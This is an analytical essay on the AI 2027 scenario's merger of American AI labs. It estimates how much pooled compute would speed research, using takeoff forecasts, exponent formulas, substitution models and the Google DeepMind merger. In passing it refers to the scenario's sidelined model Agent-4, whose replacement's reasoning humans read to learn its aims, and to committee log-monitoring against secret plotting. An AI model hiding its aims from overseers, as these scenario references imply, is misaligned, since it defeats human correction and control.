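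Serving customers also takes up chips. Dean estimates that the leader used about a third of its compute to serve customers in 2024, and expects that share to fall to 18% by the third quarter of 2027. Suppose OpenBrain uses 18% of its compute to serve customers and its competitors, which depend more on sales, use 28%. If the merged company keeps all of those customers, the compute left for its own work rises by a factor of 2.3 instead of 2.5. If it drops the competitors' customers, the factor is 2.8, but it loses revenue that helps pay for the chips. Many of those customers would have nowhere else to go. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

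The labs use different kinds of chips. Google makes its own, called TPUs, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that they provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100 equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single campus. In a merger around OpenAI, which used mainly Nvidia chips, nearly half of the added compute would probably have been TPUs or Trainium2 chips, if DeepMind's mix resembled Google's. To run code tuned for Nvidia's software on a TPU, engineers have to adapt it, test it and often rewrite the parts that matter most for speed.

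In the story, mixed chips slow DeepCent down for a month or two, but OpenBrain has no such trouble after its own merger. OpenBrain has better AI programmers than DeepCent, so perhaps it would need only weeks to get the different chips working together. Anthropic already uses Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium at once, which is good evidence that one developer can manage all three, but it built up that ability over years with help from the companies that make the chips.

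Distance matters most for a single large training run, in which chips must constantly exchange results. OpenBrain's data centers are spread across the country, but in Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario it spends billions of dollars on fiber cables so that they work almost as if they were next door. Its competitors' sites would not have those links on the first day of a merger. Distance matters much less for experiments, because researchers can run thousands of small ones separately and send back only the results. Dean expects experiments to be the leader's largest use of compute by the end of 2027, with no big new pre-training runs that year, so distance should slow a merged OpenBrain only a little.

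Security is harder to deal with, because each data center that runs OpenBrain's best model needs a copy of it, which gives spies another place to steal the weights. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe OpenBrain closing most of its data centers' outside connections after the theft of Agent-2, while keeping the fast links between sites that train together, under extra encryption and monitoring. Each competitor's site would need similar work before it could hold the newest model. Until then, the merged company could use the less secure sites for older models and low-risk experiments, much as DeepCent does with its chips outside the guarded zone.

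### Whether a 20-point deduction is enough

AI 2027 leaves 20 percentage points of American compute out of the merger to allow for distance, security and some customers, but it doesn't give leases or incompatible chips as reasons.

The deduction is still larger than it looks, because OpenBrain gains only 30 of the 45 percentage points of world compute that its four named competitors hold. For the end of 2027, Dean gives Google's AI developers 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's AI developers 6%. With the leader's 20%, the five labs would have 65%, nearly all of the 70% that the story gives to American companies. The story therefore deducts a third of the competitors' compute. If 18% of that compute still went to serving customers, about 37 points would remain, and the merged company would need to use about four fifths of those effectively to reach the story's 30. That seems reasonable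 a year after the merger.

The 50% figure is too optimistic for the first month, when OpenBrain needs the chips to keep DeepCent from catching up. If only half of the 30 percentage points from the merger were ready by then, OpenBrain would have 35% of world compute. Its share would grow by a factor of 1.75, equivalent to five or six months of ordinary growth instead of nine. Premise 2 would still hold with this smaller gain.

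### A state build-up

A government could also pay for new chips. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what an American project could achieve by the end of 2027 if it combined private compute and spent the same share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak, which was 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year. Three years of such spending would support a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American companies gives a similar answer, with about 27 million H100 equivalents. The paper's final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

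Berg and Ho thought electricity would not stop such a project. Running 27 million H100 equivalents at one site would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use. Companies had recently planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and Berg and Ho put the cost of the power plants at about $8 billion. They also suggested taking power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. The Act's requisition power has lapsed, however, so the government would probably have to rely on priority orders and contracts.

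Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing resources would, by itself, give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move the trend forward by about a year, which is about half of the two-year acceleration. Their figure falls between the 3.4 times for merging the five labs and the five to seven times for a merger that also takes cloud capacity, so they seem to have had more than the labs' own chips in mind.

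The other half now looks smaller, because private companies have overtaken the spending that Berg and Ho imagined. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the largest American technology companies' spending for 2026 at about $670 billion, almost three times the Apollo figure. If American companies held about 70% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they had about 14 million, and growth of 2.6 times a year would take them past 27 million before the end of 2026. A government that wanted a much larger pool would get more from combining what companies already own than from spending on the scale of Apollo.

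Existing chips also come with buildings and power, whereas a new site needs both. Berg and Ho warn that a national project might begin during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia could not deliver the hardware. In AI 2027, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Losing that supply would severely limit a build-up but would not affect the chips already in American data centers. It would also end most of the labs' ordinary growth, so without a merger OpenBrain might need years to increase its compute 2.5-fold, rather than the nine months it could take with normal supply.

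## How much faster research would go with the merged compute

*AI 2027* doesn't calculate how much the American merger speeds up OpenBrain's research. The forecast behind the story holds compute fixed and follows the race ending, in which there is no merger. Judging by the forecast's figures, 2.5 times as much compute would make research roughly 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast. The last part of takeoff would then take two to four months instead of five and a half. Premise 3, that more compute speeds up research, is therefore very likely true, but the size of the effect depends on how well AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

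### The takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides takeoff into steps between four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer. It works 30 times as fast, and the company runs 30 copies for each of its human researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the best human researcher by twice as much as the best surpasses the company's median researcher. The last milestone is superintelligence, which has a similar advantage over the best humans at every cognitive task.

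The table gives their estimates for each step.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Time to the next milestone with AI | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
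| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | December 2027 |

These figures are medians with very wide ranges. The 80% range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 to a million years. The four-year figure leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The median date for superintelligence was April 2028, a few months later than in the story.

Dividing the human-only time by the starting multiplier would overestimate how long each step takes, because the multiplier rises during the step. If the multiplier grows exponentially with progress, the second step takes 19 / ln 10 × (1/25 − 1/250), or 0.30 years. The same formula gives 0.16 years for the third step, which also matches the published figure.

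Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecasts assume "no increases in training compute", and they list growth in training and experiment compute among the factors they had no time to model. The milestone dates they compare with the story come from the race ending. The story's writers therefore relied on their own judgment when they had OpenBrain regain its lead after the merger, and no calculation in the forecast supports it.

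To compare AI systems fairly, Kokotajlo and Lifland also calculate every company's multiplier as if it had OpenBrain's staff and compute, growing as they normally would. They explain in a footnote that AI uses large amounts of compute better than humans do, so a sudden increase in compute would otherwise raise the multiplier. They evidently expected extra chips to help a lab where AIs do the research, but they didn't estimate how much.

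### A formula for the return to compute

The simplest way to estimate the effect is to assume that the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to some power *a*, so multiplying compute by *g* multiplies the pace by *gᵃ*. If *a* is 1, doubling compute doubles the pace, and if *a* is 0, extra compute has no effect on it.

The table applies the formula to the gain in the story and to the larger gain from merging the five real labs at the end of 2025. The last column uses the takeoff forecast's figures for the two steps from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, which together take about five and a half months without a merger.

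| Exponent *a* | Pace with 2.5 times the compute | Pace with 3.4 times the compute | Researcher to superintelligence, with 2.5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 4.2 months |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 3.5 months |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 3.4 times | 2.2 months |

A merger at that stage would therefore save one to three months. Even that small saving matters in the slowdown ending, where DeepCent is only weeks from catching up.

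The extra chips still could not make up for the loss of Agent-4. OpenBrain's multiplier falls from 70 to 20 when it switches to Safer-1, so it would need to work 3.5 times as fast to recover. Even with *a* = 1, the merger would bring OpenBrain only to the equivalent of a multiplier of 50, and with *a* = 0.5, to about 32.

More compute also lets OpenBrain train a bigger model with the algorithms it already has. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given result has been falling by a factor of about 3.5 each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, using 2.5 times as much training compute gives about the same gain as nine months of algorithmic progress. But a lab with a multiplier of 20 would make nine months of progress in about two weeks, unless it was running out of easy discoveries. So during takeoff, the chips are more useful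 for speeding up research than for one larger training run.

### What determines the exponent

How much the merged compute would speed up research depends largely on whether researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments. If they are, more chips will produce more results, but if they spend most of their time writing code, the extra chips will often sit idle.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had informal survey evidence on how much extra compute speeds up research. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times as much compute would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast, probably toward the high end of that range. Six AI safety researchers on Slack gave a median of 1.18 times. Those answers imply that research speed grows with compute raised to a power between 0.07 and 0.3, which would make a merger much less useful than it is in the story.

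But the same six researchers thought that losing 90% of their compute would slow them to 60% of their current pace, which implies an exponent of 0.22. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% for researchers at the leading labs, whose work needs more chips. That implies an exponent of 0.4, and the merger would then make research 1.4 times as fast.

The second question matters more for takeoff, even though a merger adds compute. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought, much like a human who has lost most of their chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this shortage would cut a 30-fold speedup to about 7-fold, though their formula gives nearly 8. A merger would ease the shortage and raise the speedup to about 11-fold.

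They give another example of how automation raises the value of chips. Suppose a lab normally gives its most important team 20% of its compute. Giving that team all the lab's compute would make the project only about 1.5 times as fast today, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With superhuman coders, they think the project could go about 5 times as fast. The exponent for that team would rise from 0.25 to 1. A whole lab would gain less, since some of its extra chips would go to less promising projects.

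AI researchers also need chips to run on. In the takeoff forecast, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and uses 5% of them to run 200,000 copies of its AI researcher. With 2.5 times the compute, the same 5% would run 500,000 copies. The larger group would be less than 2.5 times as useful, because many copies would have the same ideas, make the same mistakes or have to wait for one another's results. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that 30 times as many researchers would make progress about 3 times as fast, with a range from 1.5 to 6, which means the speed of progress grows as the number of researchers raised to the power of about 0.32.

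If the merged developer increases its experiments and its AI workforce by the same factor, the two exponents add up to 0.72 (0.4 + 0.32), and 2.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. This is probably a better estimate than 1.4, but both exponents come from guesses.

The speedup also depends on how large the experiments need to be. If small experiments can reveal most useful algorithms, a clever lab with few chips can find them. Some improvements, however, bring most of their benefit in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a test of how far important advances depend on compute. Its researchers added known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, and measured how much compute each one saved. Thousands of small experiments might miss an advance that saves a lot of compute in a large model but little in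 a small one. A merged lab could run more of the large experiments needed to find it.

Extra chips would help less if experiments have to happen one after another. With twice as many chips, a lab can run twice as many experiments at once, but it often can't finish a single experiment twice as quickly. If each experiment takes a week and the next depends on its result, neither more chips nor faster researchers will save much time. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wants to think more about this because the team's newer model assumes that the amount of experiment compute will be the limit.

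### The exponents implied by the story

Two comparisons between OpenBrain and DeepCent in the story can be used to calculate the exponent *a*. In August 2027, DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain and advances half as fast, so *a* would be 1 if compute explained the whole difference. In February 2028, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent, but its multiplier is 200 compared with DeepCent's 150. That gives *a* = ln(200/150) / ln 5, or about 0.18.

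American cyberattacks and the precautions against them reduce China's pace by 40% in February. If DeepCent's multiplier of 150 doesn't already include this slowdown, its effective multiplier is 90, and the February exponent *a* rises to about 0.5.

These exponents are calculated from the story's numbers; Kokotajlo and colleagues did not publish them. They are very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If DeepCent uses only 75% of China's compute in August, as a footnote in the story suggests, OpenBrain has 2.7 times as much compute as DeepCent and *a* falls to about 0.7. Using the August multipliers of 25 and 10 instead of the stated pace raises *a* to 1.3.

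The two companies' models also differ in quality. In August, OpenBrain's AI may be better at choosing experiments, so compute may explain only part of its faster progress. In February, its model has to be safe as well as capable, which may hide some of the benefit of having more chips.

The takeoff forecast's strict definition assumes the same compute for every multiplier, so the February multipliers would describe only the quality of the models. OpenBrain's larger supply of chips would give it a further advantage. With *a* = 0.5, it would advance about three times as fast as DeepCent before any cyberattacks, which doesn't fit well with a story in which it is only slightly ahead. The writers probably used the multiplier more loosely, as a general measure of research speed. They may also not have checked these numbers against a single formula, since the plot didn't require it.

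### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that treats experiment compute as a separate input and lets compute grow during takeoff. The model combines experiment compute with coding labor to calculate how many useful experiments a lab can run, then multiplies that number by research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The product is the lab's research effort, which improves its algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.

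A common way to combine such inputs is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input has its own exponent and none sets a hard limit on output. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes this function as similar to the way the AI Futures Project handles labor and compute (METR 2026). In the project's full model, however, more coding adds less and less once coding is plentiful, and even unlimited coding could raise research effort only about 15-fold. To go further, a lab needs better research taste or more compute.

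With Kokotajlo's settings, AI fully automates coding in 2030, and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2029, full coding automation comes slightly later, in March 2031, but the rest of takeoff lasts about four years. Stopping the growth two years earlier delays full coding automation to 2039. In this model, compute has a large effect on takeoff even when AI does the research.

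In the model, a merger would be a sudden jump in the leading lab's compute. Experiments would increase immediately. Training would benefit more gradually in the published version of the model, which multiplies the current quality of algorithms by all the compute the lab has ever used for training. Even adding many chips would increase that total only slightly in the first weeks.

Oddly, this method treats each new algorithm as also improving the training a lab did before the algorithm was discovered. A modified version applies each algorithm only to later training. In that version, if a lab loses 90% of its research and training compute, takeoff becomes about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

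The equations behind the modified version also give an exponent for a merger. Let *α* be how strongly research effort responds to experiment compute, and let *β* be how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once the lab has adjusted to its new supply of chips, the exponent for the pace of progress at a given level of capability is:

*a* = (*α* + *β*) / (1 + *β*)

The exponent is larger than *α* because the extra chips also train models. With *α* = 0.65, the model's value when coding is plentiful, and *β* = 0.3, the exponent is about 0.73. A tenfold cut in compute then slows takeoff about 5.4 times, close to the simulated result. By the same formula, 2.5 times as much compute would make progress about twice as fast. The speedup would briefly be as high as 2.5 times while the new chips trained models using algorithms the lab already had.

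The best single estimate available for the merger in *AI 2027* is that research would go twice as fast, close to the 1.9 times suggested by the survey figures. The two estimates are not independent, because the model's parameters also rely on surveys of AI researchers and on judgments by some of the same people. The simulations tested a cut in compute, whereas a merger would add unfamiliar chips that the lab might use less well.

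#### Models with a single developer

Some models of takeoff cannot show the effect of a merger, because they treat all AI research as one project. In Epoch AI's GATE model, for example, the research budget comes from the output of the whole world economy. The model treats ten labs with a tenth of the money each the same as one lab with all of it, so it in effect assumes that developers pool their work. A forecast of fast progress from such a model is therefore not an argument for a merger, and labs that stayed separate might progress more slowly than the forecast.

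The AI Futures Model tracks the compute of one leading lab, so a user can simulate a merger by adding the other labs' chips. But the model doesn't include separate rivals whose discoveries the leader might copy. Some of the leader's past progress came from ideas other labs published, and a calculation that only adds their compute leaves out what those labs would have discovered on their own.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, covers in more detail how software improves after AI has taken over all of the research. It leaves out increases in compute, which other models cover, so it provides a baseline for a merger but doesn't estimate the merger's effect.

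### Objections to the forecast of a fast takeoff

One common objection relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a program spends 10% of its time on a task that nobody can speed up, the whole program can't run more than 10 times as fast. Critics argue that AI research contains many such tasks, including collecting data, managing large training runs and judging whether a model's answers are good.

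Suppose research involves 200 activities, each taking at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives no help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work takes as long as before, so research can never go more than 100 times as fast, let alone 2,000 times. In practice, small delays often become a problem long before such extreme speedups.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better decisions can save work as well as time. If AI chooses experiments that are twice as informative, a lab needs only half as many, even if each takes as long as before. The milestones also limit the objection, because a superhuman AI researcher must be at least as good as the best humans, and 30 times as fast, at any task that would hold up the project. No thinking task can therefore remain at human speed. The critic who pressed the objection furthest later agreed that much of it came from misunderstanding the milestones. The remaining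 disagreement was mainly about how long it would take to build such a system.

Amdahl's law still limits how much research can speed up, because parts of it don't depend on thought. A training run needs a certain number of calculations however clever its designer is. The speedup therefore depends on how much compute is available and whether good research can be done with less.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think greater research skill can speed up research without more chips. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone there were as good as the best researcher rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, on the same number of chips. About two thirds of the effect, in multiplicative terms, came from better choices of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that skill stops mattering at the top of the human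 range, and they think AI could go far beyond that range.

Eight answers from friends are weak evidence for a multiplier of 2,000. The labs do pay their best researchers extremely well, which supports the idea that talent matters even when compute is scarce. But those researchers may also be valuable because the labs give them more chips, and it is hard to tell from the survey how much of their value comes from talent and how much from the chips.

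#### Whether progress would speed up or run out

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI made a related objection about diminishing returns. Economists studying takeoff often use a number called *r*, which measures how many times the output of AI researchers doubles when the total research done so far doubles. On a fixed supply of chips, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each successive doubling takes less time, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Erdil and Barnett thought *r* was probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data, in which case AI might make algorithms less than 10 times as efficient before the acceleration ended.

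Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that such estimates mostly measure how much less compute is needed to reach an old level of ability. They leave out new abilities that older methods could not have reached with any amount of compute. Their own estimate of *r* was as high as 4, compared with Davidson's 1.2 at the time. The difference came mainly from intuition about those new abilities, which are much harder to measure than savings in compute.

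The AI Futures Project has since moved closer to its critics' view. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the newer model's median case, with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as sharply as in the earlier forecast. In the slower simulations, AI's rapid self-improvement stops, and reaching superintelligence requires more chips.

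That change makes the merger more important than in the original forecast. OpenBrain doesn't need its competitors' data centers if better algorithms alone can produce superintelligence in a year, but if progress on a fixed supply of chips slows, 2.5 times as much compute could keep it going longer.

The physicist who writes as titotal published another critique in June 2025, mostly about when superhuman coders would arrive. It criticized a growth curve that reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. The AI Futures Project still prefers a similar curve, because the curve must eventually reach infinity if an AI can beat humans at tasks of any length. But it found that its earlier model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug, and it now expects superhuman coders three to five years later than it did before. These corrections affect when a merger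 might become attractive more than how much it would speed up research.

#### Whether labor can replace compute

Economists use a formula called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, to describe how easily one input can replace another. Cobb-Douglas is a special case. If research labor and compute are good substitutes, a lab with enough AI researchers can get by with few chips, but if they are complements, each is of little use without the other.

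Evidence from other industries is of limited help. Studies of factories find that machines and workers are complements, but a factory worker can't redesign the machine to need less electricity, whereas an AI researcher may be able to design an experiment that needs less compute.

A more direct method is to compare what AI labs spend on researchers and on research compute as wages and compute prices change. If chips become cheaper relative to researchers and labs respond by using many more chips per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. But frontier models have grown at the same time, so labs may have bought those chips because each useful experiment now has to be larger. Adjusting for this can make researchers and compute look like complements instead. With only a few labs and about ten years of data, we can't tell which explanation is right.

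Past data also doesn't cover labs with millions of tireless AI researchers and a fixed supply of chips, so nobody has seen how far such researchers could reduce the compute they need. Lifland thinks labs with plenty of AI labor would move toward research that uses fewer chips, and the AI Futures Model leaves this out. If he is right, the compute shortage and the benefit of a merger will both be smaller than the model suggests.

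### Why a merger helps most when takeoff is slow

The harder it is to replace compute with labor, the slower takeoff is and the more a merger helps. The table shows this with a simple constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula that gives labor and compute equal weight. In the example, a lab first gets 100 times as much research labor from AI, and then 2.5 times as much compute from a merger.

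| How well labor replaces compute | Speedup from AI labor alone | Further speedup from the merger | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 4.9 times |
| Moderately (Cobb-Douglas, elasticity 1) | 10 times | 1.6 times | 16 times |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 30 times | 1.1 times | 34 times |

If labor is a poor substitute for compute, a hundredfold increase in labor only doubles the pace of research, because experiments take up nearly all the time. Almost every added chip then produces more research. If labor is a good substitute, AI researchers have already found ways around the compute shortage, and a merger makes research only 11% faster.

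It is difficult to believe both in the fastest takeoffs and in large benefits from a merger. If AI researchers can make progress thousands of times faster on the same chips, taking over a competitor's data centers should add little. The case for merging the labs is stronger if chips hold research back, but then takeoff should also last longer. *AI 2027* falls in between, with a multiplier that reaches the thousands and a chip shortage serious enough to make the merger worthwhile.

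In a longer takeoff, the merger would still add only as much compute as nine months of ordinary growth. If the merged developer and an unmerged one both kept growing at the rate Dean expected for the leader, the merged one would reach each later milestone at most nine months sooner. This is because nine months after the merger date, the unmerged developer would have as much compute as the merged one started with, plus the results of nine more months of research.

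Even if a merger doubled the pace of research, it could shorten a five-year takeoff by at most about nine months, unless a war or some other problem slowed the growth in compute. In the much shorter takeoff of *AI 2027*, it would save one to three months.

A merger would help very little in a slow takeoff where research has to wait for long experiments that can't run at the same time, or for data from the outside world, because more chips wouldn't shorten the wait. Before any merger, a lab could test whether this was the problem by giving one team several times its usual compute and measuring how much sooner it finished. OpenBrain could run that test on its own data centers, and the result would be better evidence for the president than any of the current surveys.

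## What merging costs in time, staff and competing ideas

The American merger in *AI 2027* sets OpenBrain back almost not at all. The talks with five companies, the presidential order, the sale of their chips and the change of leadership all happen in November 2027. On that schedule, it is easy to accept premise 4, that the gains from merging outweigh the losses. But if the merger stopped OpenBrain's research for three months, the company would probably reach superintelligence later than it would have without merging. Closing labs that were nearly as good as OpenBrain would also mean losing discoveries that extra chips might not replace.

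### A merger in one month

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect some trouble among the new leaders, whom they describe as "full of people with big egos". The whole Oversight Committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how OpenBrain's models should behave. Members can also read logs of one another's conversations with the models, so that nobody gets secret help plotting against the rest. Up to 20 people with competing interests would have to agree on the Spec while OpenBrain trained a new model roughly every month, but nothing in the story suggests that this slows the work.

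The employees are surprisingly cooperative too. In October, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after intense staff protests. A month later, much of the staff of five competitors moves to OpenBrain under new bosses, and the story mentions no protest.

Kokotajlo and colleagues would probably answer that the staff hardly matter by then. AI 2027 uses this reasoning for May 2027, when new security clearance rules lead OpenBrain to sideline or fire some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who worry about AI safety. It calls the loss only somewhat costly, because AI already does so much of the work. By June, most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. A lab in that position wouldn't need to teach new colleagues its code, because it could copy its AI researchers,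 which already know the code, onto a competitor's chips.

This is a good defense for research labor, but AIs can't sign a lease, search a building for listening devices or make a committee reach a decision. In the slowdown ending, people also resume part of the research. They read Safer-1's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do, and their judgment affects what OpenBrain trains next.

The defense fails if the merger comes before AI does most of the research. Aschenbrenner's Project and Plan B in *AI 2040* both start at that earlier stage, when a merger would interrupt the people progress still depends on. Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to accept this, since they allow about a year for the Chinese merger, which begins while people still do most of the work. A government that merges its labs early to be ready in time should expect a schedule closer to the Chinese one than the American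 one.

### How long the gain takes to cover the delay

Suppose research stops completely for *d* months during a merger and then runs *s* times as fast as before. After *t* months, counted from the start of the stop, the merged project has done *s*(*t* − *d*) months' worth of research at the old pace. Without the merger it would have done *t* months' worth. The two are equal when *s*(*t* − *d*) = *t*, which gives:

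*t* = *sd* / (*s* − 1)

The table applies this to speed gains from 1.3 to 2.5, the range that 2.5 times the compute might bring. The last column gives the longest stop that the merged project could make up within three months, the time from the November merger to February 2028, when OpenBrain is ahead again.

| Pace after the merger | Time to catch up after a one-month stop | After a three-month stop | Longest stop it can make up in three months |
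|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.3 months | 13 months | 0.7 months |
| 1.6 times | 2.7 months | 8 months | 1.1 months |
| 2 times | 2 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 2.5 times | 1.7 months | 5 months | 1.8 months |

If research becomes 1.6 times as fast, a one-month stop leaves OpenBrain barely better off by February. A three-month stop would end just as OpenBrain pulls ahead in the story. Even with the largest speed gain, the company would need until April to get back to where it would have been.

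The formula also holds when research is accelerating, as long as the merger speeds up every stage by the same factor. If work stops for *d* months and then runs *s* times as fast, a milestone that would have taken *T* months takes *d* + *T*/*s*. In the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes about five and a half months. With *s* = 1.6, a one-month stop would cut that to 4.4 months, but a three-month stop would lengthen it to 6.4. A three-month stop would matter much less in a takeoff lasting several years, but the project could then also get much of the benefit by buying chips in the ordinary way.

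A complete stop is the worst case. If OpenBrain worked at half speed for three months and then twice as fast as before, it would catch up to where it would have been without the merger after four and a half months instead of six. It might not slow down at all, because its own data centers could keep running while engineers prepared the competitors' chips. In that case, the merger would put it ahead as soon as the first new chips came online.

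The harm from a merger therefore depends mostly on how much it disrupts the leading lab. OpenBrain could limit the disruption by keeping its managers, leaving its best engineers on their own projects and bringing in one site at a time. But each precaution would make the merger slower or smaller. For example, adapting code to unfamiliar chips would fall to the engineers OpenBrain least wants to distract. The new executives might also object that their committee seats gave them no say in the research.

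### Google Brain and DeepMind

The best real case is Google's merger of its two leading AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been separate for years. Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014. On April 20, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it was combining the two groups as Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

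Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind and took over the group formed by its merger with Google Brain, told staff in a message published by Google DeepMind (2023) that they needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how they made decisions. He wrote that the merger would bring together the two groups' researchers with the computing power and infrastructure to build the next generation of AI. Someone might give much the same reasons for merging a country's labs. The leadership team came from both groups, and a new scientific board oversaw the research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023).

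The first joint model, Gemini, came out in December 2023, about seven and a half months after the merger was announced. Model development continued in the meantime. Google released another language model, PaLM 2, in May and said then that Gemini was already in training. An account quoted in the newsletter post *Google* describes some employees coordinating across eight time zones to finish Gemini quickly. It also quotes a former senior engineer who thought the merger had given people a sense of purpose again.

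A year after the merger, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Google's *Building for our AI future* that it had helped speed up development of the Gemini models. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can know how fast the two groups would have progressed separately. Google was also still gathering its model builders in one place. Pichai announced that more of these teams would move into Google DeepMind, and Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* quotes him explaining that this would simplify development by concentrating the most compute-intensive work. Google later moved the developers of AI Studio and the Gemini API there too, according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google’s DeepMind for faster progress*.

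The staff had mixed feelings about the merger. The Decoder, drawing on a report in The Information, said that it had not gone smoothly and that Hassabis was "deeply frustrated" with it and with Google's focus on commercial products. He also reportedly complained about the number of employees leaving for OpenAI. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees fourteen months after the merger, a period longer than the whole takeoff in *AI 2027*. PYMNTS's summary of the interviews, *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, says that some researchers resented guidelines they felt management had forced on them, and that the pressure was wearing people out.

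More people have left since then. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, joined OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, joined Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026). Two months later Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and its parent company's chief scientist. Competing labs pay famous researchers enormous sums, so a three-year-old merger can't fairly be blamed for all of this. But the departures show how easily top researchers can leave. After a national merger they would have no other American frontier lab to join, so more of them might stay, though some would presumably retire or go abroad.

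Brain and DeepMind were also unusually easy to combine. One company already owned both, so there were no shareholders to buy out and no grounds for a lawsuit over the chips. Both could use Google's own hardware. Nobody needed a security clearance, and no government official sat on the board. By contrast, the merger in *AI 2027* joins six companies that have competed for years and puts them under military supervision. A government role might itself drive people away. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind was struggling to contain an employee revolt over its defense work.

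The Google merger suggests that a lab can keep producing good models while it merges, which supports *AI 2027*. But it also suggests that the disruption lasts much longer than a month. The main reason to expect OpenBrain to do better is that it would have AI systems to do most of the integration work, which Google did not have in 2023.

### When no lab is clearly ahead

The president in *AI 2027* has an obvious company to build the merger around, but in reality the lead changes often. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, it changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. A president who chose the top lab at the start of a two-month negotiation might well find that another had overtaken it by the end. The index somewhat overstates the problem, because it covers only models that outsiders can test, and a lab can move up or down by releasing a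 model earlier or later. But officials would have a hard time ranking the unreleased models, since each lab would have a strong reason to exaggerate how capable its own were.

Gatlen, who published a long response to *AI 2027*, made this one of his main objections. He quotes Scott Alexander's defense that in most industries one company leads in technology, even if only by a few months, and that a fast takeoff would turn a small lead in time into a large gap in ability. The arithmetic supports Alexander, because when AI makes algorithms improve 25 times as fast, a one-month lead is worth about two years of research by humans alone.

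Gatlen finds this inconsistent with the rest of the story, in which DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while Anthropic and Google DeepMind drop out of sight. The story explains part of the difference, since DeepCent steals a model and gets help from a whole country's AI industry. But Gatlen points out that American labs can learn from OpenBrain's released models and hire its staff. That would keep them close, at least until research moved too fast for a new employee's knowledge to be much use.

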